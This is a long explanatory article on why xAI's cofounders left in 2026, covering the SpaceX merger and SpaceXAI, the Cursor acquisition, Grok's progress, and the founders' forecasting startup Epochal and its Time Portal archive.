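| Imagine | Image and video generation | Guodong Zhang |
| Macrohard | AI agents that do the work of whole companies | Toby Pohlen |

Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen were cofounders. No team worked mainly on reasoning, as Wu's had, or on research and safety, which Ba had led. Reasoning work presumably went to the Grok and coding teams, since their models depend on it. It was not obvious which team would handle safety.

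Musk may have eliminated Wu's and Ba's positions, or he may have planned the new structure around their departures. The order of events would help settle this, but accounts differ. Bloomberg wrote that Musk restructured xAI after the two exits. Musk posted on Wednesday that the reorganization had happened "a few days ago", which could mean before Wu resigned on Monday.

### Whether Musk dismissed Wu and Ba

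At the meeting, Musk said some people are "better suited for the early stages of a company" but "less suited for the later stages". On X, he wrote that the reorganization was meant to improve speed and "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He didn't name anyone.

TechCrunch took the post to mean that the departures weren't voluntary and wrote of "forced co-founder exits". Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, stayed closer to what Musk wrote, noting that he hadn't specified which departures were voluntary. Musk could have meant people other than Wu and Ba, who are only two of the eleven people on TechCrunch's own list of farewell posts from February 6 to 12.

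The farewell posts also leave it unclear whether Wu and Ba chose to leave. Wu wrote that he had resigned. Ba wrote only that it was his "last day at xAI", which would be true whether he quit or was dismissed. Companies often let senior people announce their own exits, and people who have just lost a job rarely want to say so in public.

The difference between quitting and being fired may also be small at Musk's companies. Theo Wayt wrote in The Information that when Musk focuses on a problem, he either fires people "or makes their lives so miserable they quit", and that this seemed to have happened again. Wayt's impression was informed by his reporting the week before on Musk's dissatisfaction with Grok's progress, but he did not attribute that impression to Wu or Ba.

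Musk had a reason to present the exits as his decision, because SpaceX was preparing to go public and investors might worry if founders were choosing to leave xAI. His account is still fairly plausible for Ba, who had reportedly lost responsibilities months earlier. It is less plausible for Wu, whom Musk had promoted in 2025, though Musk can change his mind about people quickly.

Nothing suggests that Musk pushed out the other four. He publicly thanked Igor Babuschkin and wished Greg Yang a quick recovery. Kyle Kosic and Christian Szegedy left one to two years before the reorganization.

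### Pressure to catch up

According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that Ba resigned after tensions in the technical team over demands to improve xAI's models. Musk wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. This appears to be the only press report that directly ties one of the six to a dispute inside the company.

xAI did have a lot of catching up to do. In January 2026, Grok's website received about 3.4 percent of the traffic to AI chatbots, compared with 64.5 percent for ChatGPT and 21.5 percent for Google's Gemini, according to Similarweb figures that Babu and Hu cite. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Grok because many people use it inside X. But Musk was also frustrated with xAI's "companions", chatbot characters that attracted less use than the company had expected, according to Nolan's summary of the Financial Times report.

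Some of the pressure may have come from managers below Musk who promised him too much. Il Sole 24 Ore, also citing the Financial Times, reports that employees complained of unrealistic expectations about the technical progress promised to him.

The report establishes that the tensions came before Ba's resignation, but not that they caused it. It also doesn't say whether he objected to Musk's demands or was one of the people who failed to meet them.

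Two former employees had a different complaint. They told Hayden Field of The Verge that xAI was copying its rivals instead of trying anything new (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). "Everything is a catch-up," one said. Vahid Kazemi, a machine learning researcher who left in January, wrote publicly that "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring". Ba had helped invent two of the field's standard tools, so boredom is as plausible a motive for him as exhaustion, but he hasn't said he felt either.

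The argument about Wu is circumstantial. He led reasoning, a major factor in how a model compares with its rivals, so Musk's dissatisfaction with Grok must have concerned his work to some degree. Musk did express dissatisfaction, writing in March that xAI "was not built right first time around", as Bloomberg reported. But no source, named or unnamed, has described a conflict between Musk and Wu.

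Pressure explains the earlier exits less well. Babuschkin praised xAI's speed in his farewell post, and Szegedy has talked about the appeal of formal mathematics. Kosic gave no reason for going to OpenAI, which xAI was trying to catch up with.

### Long hours and Musk's demands

Musk called the work "a grind" at the February meeting, while inviting people to apply. Kazemi told NBC News that he had worked about 12 hours a day and that the job also took up weekends and holidays (NBC News' *Musk addresses wave of departures from xAI*).

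*Elon Musk hit by exodus of senior staff over burnout and politics* (2025), a September 2025 Financial Times investigation carried by The Irish Times, is the fullest account. The Financial Times spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees of Musk's companies. Mike Liberatore, xAI's finance chief, left after 102 days and said he had worked more than 120 hours a week. Robert Keele, its general counsel, wrote that he didn't see his two toddlers enough. He marked his exit with an AI-generated video of a lawyer in a suit, screaming and shoveling molten coal.

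Liberatore's departure shows how hard it is to isolate one cause. He said he loved working hard, and he next joined OpenAI, which is also a demanding workplace. People who knew about the disputes said he had also clashed with members of Musk's inner circle over xAI's structure and its tough financial targets.

Of the six, only Yang linked his exit to the workload, in the post that Bloomberg Law quoted. His diagnosis, though, would have been reason enough to stop working in any job. Wu and Babuschkin wrote fondly of xAI's intensity when they left.

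Such praise is weak evidence that the hours didn't bother them. The Financial Times found that few people who leave Musk's companies criticize him, because they fear retribution. It also found that many had left happily, to start companies or take a break after long service. A founder would likely post a friendly farewell in either case.

Long hours alone also can't explain the timing, because xAI had demanded them for years. Something else must account for Wu and Ba leaving a day apart. Exhaustion could have made them more willing to leave when the merger or the reorganization gave them an opportunity.

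The investigation found that Musk's politics also caused discontent, especially his support for Donald Trump and for far-right figures in the United States and Europe. Some employees dreaded discussing his politics with their families. None of the six has given this as a reason for leaving, and no report attributes it to them.

### Shares after the merger

Curry wrote that more founders would probably leave to "cash in on their highly valued stock options" after SpaceX bought xAI. Field made the related point that people with valuable shares could more easily afford to pursue their own ideas. Both inferred this from the size of the deal, and neither cited anyone who had left for this reason.

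Wu and Ba resigned about a week after the merger, which fits that explanation. But SpaceX's planned stock market listing was four months away, so most people couldn't easily sell their shares yet. It isn't public whether Wu or Ba had the cash option that some executives received, how many shares they owned, or whether they gave any up by leaving.

Startups usually hand over shares gradually, often over four years, to discourage people from leaving, and many give none until the first anniversary. Kosic left after about eleven months, so under those terms he would have received no shares. Founders often negotiate better terms, and his are unknown, but money from xAI shares is unlikely to explain his departure.

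Kazemi suggested that the merger drove people away for nearly the opposite reason. He told NBC News that many had realized xAI wouldn't be the "high-growth company" they had expected, because a small AI lab can grow much faster than "a trillion-dollar space company". People who believed that would want shares in a smaller company. But Kazemi had resigned a week before the merger was announced, so he was describing his colleagues' reasons, and he didn't mention Wu or Ba.

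The merger could therefore have been a reason for those two to leave, but not for Kosic, Szegedy or Babuschkin. Yang left less than two weeks before it, but there is no reason to think he left for anything other than his illness.

### Money for new companies

Investors were eager to fund AI researchers who left big laboratories, and three of the people on TechCrunch's list said they were starting something new with other former xAI engineers. One of them, Roland Gavrilescu, had left in November to found Nuraline, a company building AI agents. In February he announced another venture with former colleagues.

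Babuschkin is the clearest example among the six of a cofounder who wanted to run something of his own, because he said on the day he left that he was starting an investment firm. River AI got its funding a year later, and there is no sign that he had the company in mind when he resigned.

Szegedy went to a startup and then to Math, Inc., but he says the research attracted him, and there is no evidence about what he was paid. Wu hinted at a startup in his farewell remark about small teams, but ten months later neither he nor Ba had announced one. That publicly known record gives some reason to doubt that easy money drew the two of them away.

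Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters*, again based on the Financial Times, lists burnout and better offers from established rivals among the reasons researchers kept leaving that spring. OpenAI had already hired Uday Ruddarraju, who oversaw infrastructure engineering at xAI and X. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching engineers to get code and data center secrets. OpenAI called the lawsuit harassment.

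Kosic is the only one of the six who went straight to a major competitor. Curry writes that OpenAI recruited him, which may be true, but it isn't public who approached whom or what OpenAI offered. Kosic had also worked at OpenAI before, so he already knew the company.

### Safety and the image scandal

The scandal over Grok's sexualized images of real people peaked in the weeks before Wu and Ba left. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*, an article from that February, puts the total at more than 1 million images, including deepfakes of women and minors.

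Besides the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia and the British investigation, officials in the United States and the European Union called for stricter action against Grok or a temporary ban, according to Curry. French authorities raided X's offices in the first week of February, days before Wu resigned. At the staff meeting, xAI presented its output of images as a success, saying it had produced six times as many as Nano Banana, Google's image tool.

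Field's two anonymous sources blamed the company's management. The first, who had left earlier in 2026, said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He said xAI had let its safety team go and kept little review beyond basic filters for material such as child abuse images. The second said that for a long time engineers released changes without any human review. He thought Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship.

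These are serious claims from people who worked there, and the two accounts largely agree. Field also checked the organization chart Musk had published and found no safety team on it. But neither source was speaking about the six cofounders. The Decoder made that connection in its headline, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, based on the same two interviews. The interviews support only the claim that some employees were unhappy about safety.

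The scandal is most relevant to Ba's departure, because his job included safety. If the first source is right, Ba may have been left responsible for safety with nobody to do the work, which would be a strong reason to leave. Musk may just as well have blamed him for the scandal. But Ba wrote that he was proud of the team, and the Financial Times linked his exit to the models' performance, which is evidence against both explanations. Wu worked on reasoning, and nothing connects him to the image tool.

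Kosic, Szegedy and Babuschkin had all left before the images appeared, but the unease about safety also predated the images. In September 2025, The Irish Times quoted a person who said Musk loyalists were making safety decisions that were "very concerning for people internally". It also reported that Grok had praised Hitler after Musk ordered changes to make it less "woke". The article makes it somewhat more likely that Babuschkin had concerns about xAI itself when he left, but it doesn't attribute any to him.

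### The evidence for each founder

In the table, direct evidence means a statement by the founder or a press report specifically about that founder. Everything in the last column is based on timing or on what was happening to other people at xAI.

| Founder | Direct evidence | Timing or inference only |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | None | A better offer from OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | His interviews about wanting to work on formal mathematics | Money for startups |
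| Igor Babuschkin | His post about AI safety and starting an investment firm | Alarm at Grok's behavior; long hours |
| Greg Yang | His post about Lyme disease, which he linked to overwork | None |
| Tony Wu | His post about a "next chapter" and the power of small teams | Reorganization; Grok's slow progress; merger; plans for a company |
| Jimmy Ba | Financial Times report of tensions over model performance | Reorganization; merger; image scandal; boredom |

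Direct evidence points to a conflict only in Ba's case, and that evidence comes from a newspaper report he hasn't publicly confirmed. Szegedy, Babuschkin and Yang gave reasons for leaving that fit what they did next. Why Kosic and Wu left is unknown.

### Founder exits at other laboratories

Nolan called the scale of the exits at xAI unusual, even in an industry where researchers often change jobs, but gave no figures for other companies. Curry compared xAI with OpenAI, which lost Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Jan Leike after a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. But of those three, only Sutskever was a founder, and he left when OpenAI was more than eight years old.

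It is fairer to compare the companies at the same age. xAI lost six of its twelve founders in the 31 months after its launch. OpenAI started in December 2015 with eleven founders and lost at least three in its first three years: Musk, Andrej Karpathy (who went to Tesla) and Diederik Kingma (who had invented Adam with Ba). The full number is probably higher, because the departures of lesser-known founders got little press coverage. Anthropic, founded in 2021, still had all seven of its founders after three years. xAI's losses were far heavier than Anthropic's, but perhaps not much heavier than OpenAI's at a similar age.

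## The other five founders leave by the end of March 2026

When Jimmy Ba left, five of Elon Musk's eleven cofounders still worked at xAI, and Musk had just put three of them in charge of teams. About seven weeks later, all five had left. xAI stopped being a separate company that spring and became the AI arm of SpaceX.

| Founder | Left in 2026 | Work at xAI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Pohlen | February 26 | Led Macrohard | None given; planned to rest |
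| Zihang Dai | Week of March 9 | Researcher | None given |
| Guodong Zhang | March 12 | Led image and video generation | Reportedly took the blame for the coding product |
| Manuel Kroiss | March, exact day unknown | Led pretraining and coding | None given |
| Ross Nordeen | March 27 | Musk's de facto chief of staff | None given |

### Pohlen and Macrohard

Pohlen left 16 days after Musk put him in charge of Macrohard in the February reorganization. "Three years, thousands of PRs, and a million jokes," he wrote on X. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program's code. He thanked Musk for taking him on and said his priorities were to sleep more than eight hours, write down what he had learned and then think about what to do next, according to Business Today (2026). Musk replied with appreciation, as Sen reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps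 Down* (2026).

The remark about sleep fits the long hours that other former employees described, but Pohlen didn't complain about them. He left oddly soon after taking over one of the company's four teams. He may already have been planning to go, or the new job may have changed his mind about staying.

Within three weeks, xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard, which *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calls the company's biggest AI bet. Musk brought in Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, to restart it, according to *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* (Curry, 2026). The loss of Macrohard's leader probably contributed to the pause, but Musk was also combining xAI's work on agents with Tesla's at the time, and that alone could have delayed the project.

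### Dai and Zhang

Dai left early in the week of March 9. He gave no public reason, and the xAI badge disappeared from his X profile, according to Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026).

Zhang announced his own exit on X that Thursday, March 12. Two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that he had taken the blame for problems with the coding product and that Musk had relieved him of his main duties, according to Reuters. It isn't clear why he was blamed, since in the February structure Kroiss ran coding and Zhang ran image and video generation. Musk may have reassigned responsibilities again since then, or Zhang may have had a role in coding that the published structure didn't show.

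Curry writes that Musk's criticism of xAI's performance at a staff meeting led Zhang and Dai to resign. This fits the Financial Times report in Zhang's case, but there is little evidence for it in Dai's case beyond his leaving in the same week.

### "Not built right"

On the day Zhang announced he was leaving, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". He added that Tesla had once gone through something similar.

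The Next Web took this as support for the founders' decision to leave, since Musk was admitting that the product had failed. But the founders had built the company with him, so he may equally have been criticizing their work. He didn't say what the mistakes were or who had made them.

The most urgent problem was coding. "Grok is currently behind in coding," Musk told a conference that week, saying a long staff meeting on the subject had made him late. Grok trailed two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Employees worried that Grok's training data was part of the cause, Tangermann wrote in *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up*, citing the Financial Times. The market for coding tools was worth $7.65 billion in 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a forecast of $22.2 billion by 2030.

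The rebuilding largely meant replacing people. Managers from SpaceX and Tesla, whom the Financial Times called "fixers", audited xAI's staff and fired several whose work they considered inadequate. xAI hired two senior employees, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, from Cursor, a startup that makes an AI coding assistant. Musk and a colleague also reviewed old job applications. Musk publicly apologized to talented people xAI had rejected, and recruiters contacted some of them again, often offering better pay. Current employees complained that the upheaval was hurting morale.

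Tesla had staff at xAI and also invested $2 billion in it in January. Tesla shareholders are suing Musk, arguing that he directed Tesla's money into his own private company.

### Kroiss and Nordeen

Kroiss told people in March that he was leaving. Nordeen, whom Business Insider called Musk's "right-hand operator", left on Friday, March 27. Firstpost's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses final co-founders amid exits* (2026) also reported both departures. Neither man gave a public reason. Nordeen had followed Musk from Tesla, so his exit is harder to attribute to a researcher's frustration with Grok.

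Musk was now the only founder left. Eight of the other eleven had gone since Greg Yang stepped back on January 20, just over nine weeks earlier. Asia Business Daily reported that Musk made light of the losses, saying he regretted few of the departures.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

On May 6, Musk wrote on X that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company, "so it will just be SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX". SpaceX had owned xAI since February, so its ownership did not change. The company changed its X handle and logo in early July, when it completed its integration into SpaceX, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026). It has since become the SpaceX Super Intelligence group.

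Also on May 6, the company announced an agreement to give Anthropic, a direct competitor, access to Colossus 1, as reported in Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). Colossus 1 was the Memphis machine that Igor Babuschkin had been proud of building in 120 days. SpaceX still had Colossus II for its own models.

SpaceX listed its shares on June 12, 2026, at $135 each, the price it had expected. Anyone who had kept xAI shares through the merger now owned stock in a public company, though early shareholders often have to wait months after a listing to sell.

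### The purchase of Cursor

Musk had already hired two people from Cursor when SpaceX announced in April that it had the right to buy the whole company for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it. On June 16, four days after the listing, SpaceX said it would buy Cursor, and the deal took effect on August 14, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

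The price was about twice Cursor's valuation the previous November, and almost a quarter of what SpaceX had paid for xAI. Unlike xAI, Cursor had a coding product that professional programmers already used. SpaceX pointed to Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers", which WTOP (2026) interprets as access to a new group of customers. Cursor gained computing power to train its own models.

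SpaceX paid entirely in shares. Fortune (2026) argued that the deal had in theory cost Musk almost nothing, because SpaceX's stock had risen so much since the listing. A higher price does mean that existing owners give up a smaller part of the company, since $60 billion is about 444 million shares at $135 each but only 300 million at $200. But they still give up shares they could otherwise have sold for $60 billion, so "almost nothing" is an exaggeration.

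### Where Grok stands

SpaceXAI and Cursor had been training models together since April. In July, an internal memo compared their first joint model with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as Constantin reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (2026). The joint model was probably Grok 4.5, which Musk promised to release to the public on July 9, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026).

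Grok 4.6 followed on August 12. SpaceXAI claimed it was as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hall's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026) reported that the model matched GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of AI performance and that its price for developers started at $2 per million input tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Musk had admitted in March that Grok was behind in coding.

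The lead has changed hands since August. SpaceX has released Grok 4.7, but as of December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

No evidence separates the effect of the founders' exits on Grok from the effects of other factors. Grok improved after they left and then fell behind again, but during those months SpaceX also brought in Cursor's engineers and competitors released new models. Some of the work behind Grok 4.5 may also date from before the last founders left.

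### Epochal

Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched a startup called Epochal on November 24, 2026. It wants to build a model that forecasts events and helps people make decisions. Epochal argues that forecasting better than humans do would change almost every industry, because every decision involves a prediction, according to 林 (2026) in *前xAI創始成員成立新創 推「時光入口」助AI模擬歷史預測未來*.

Forecasting is hard to practice on past events. People have to decide before they know the outcomes, but a language model learns from an internet that already contains them. An agent asked to estimate the chance that Britain will vote to leave the European Union in 2016 can find the result with an ordinary web search.

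Epochal's first product, Time Portal, is meant to solve this problem. It lets an agent use the web as it stood at a chosen moment between 1996 and 2026, to the minute on busy sites. It has three parts, which 量子位 described in *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026):

- Search finds only pages that were already online at the chosen time.
- Fetch opens the version of a page from that time, without later edits.
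- The sandbox is an isolated Linux computer where the agent can run programs. Its clock, software and downloads all match the chosen date, because a program released in 2024 would show an agent that it wasn't really in 2016.

An agent set to the day before the British referendum could read that day's polls and commentary, and then give a probability. The true result is known, so a program can score the forecast automatically. One common method, the Brier score, is

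(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Britain voted to leave, so a forecast of 30 percent would score 0.49 and a forecast of 60 percent would score 0.16. A single result says little, since unlikely things do happen. Over many questions, though, this score rewards honesty. If an event's real chance is q, the average score is lowest when p equals q, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. Training could then favor the methods that produced better forecasts, much as Tony Wu's STaR kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. The past provides an enormous supply of questions for this.

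Epochal tested Time Portal on 347 questions from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Its agents first made forecasts using the live web, while the outcomes were still unknown. Weeks later, agents answered the same questions using Time Portal set to the original dates. According to Constantin, the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1.

That is good evidence that Time Portal reproduces the recent web faithfully and doesn't leak much. If later news had leaked, the second set of forecasts would have moved toward the actual outcomes. The agreement between the two sets doesn't show that the forecasts were good, because a bad forecaster can be just as consistent. Going back a few weeks is also an easier test than going back to 1998, when archives saved far fewer pages.

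An agent's own memory is a harder problem. Text from 2025 mentions the referendum many times, and restricting an agent's searches doesn't remove what its model learned from that text in training. This wasn't a problem for the 347 questions because nobody knew the answers when the agents first saw them. For older events, Epochal would need models trained only on earlier text, or questions too obscure for a model to remember the answers.

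Epochal built Time Portal in 90 days, and Zhang called it a warm-up project. The archive has more than a trillion pages. Epochal has not said how it collected them or whether it has licenses to use them, which could become a legal problem if it sells access. For now, developers can try a limited version for free.

Zhang is putting $100 million of his own money into Epochal, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Epochal declined to comment on its funding, as InternetUA noted in *ШІ зазирне у минуле інтернету, щоб передбачати майбутнє* (2026), and no other investor is publicly known. Babuschkin was reportedly ready to put as much into River AI.

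Epochal's staff includes former employees of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other former xAI researchers have started companies. Eric Zelikman, who developed STaR with Wu, helped set up an AI lab called Humans& with another former colleague, Yuchen He.
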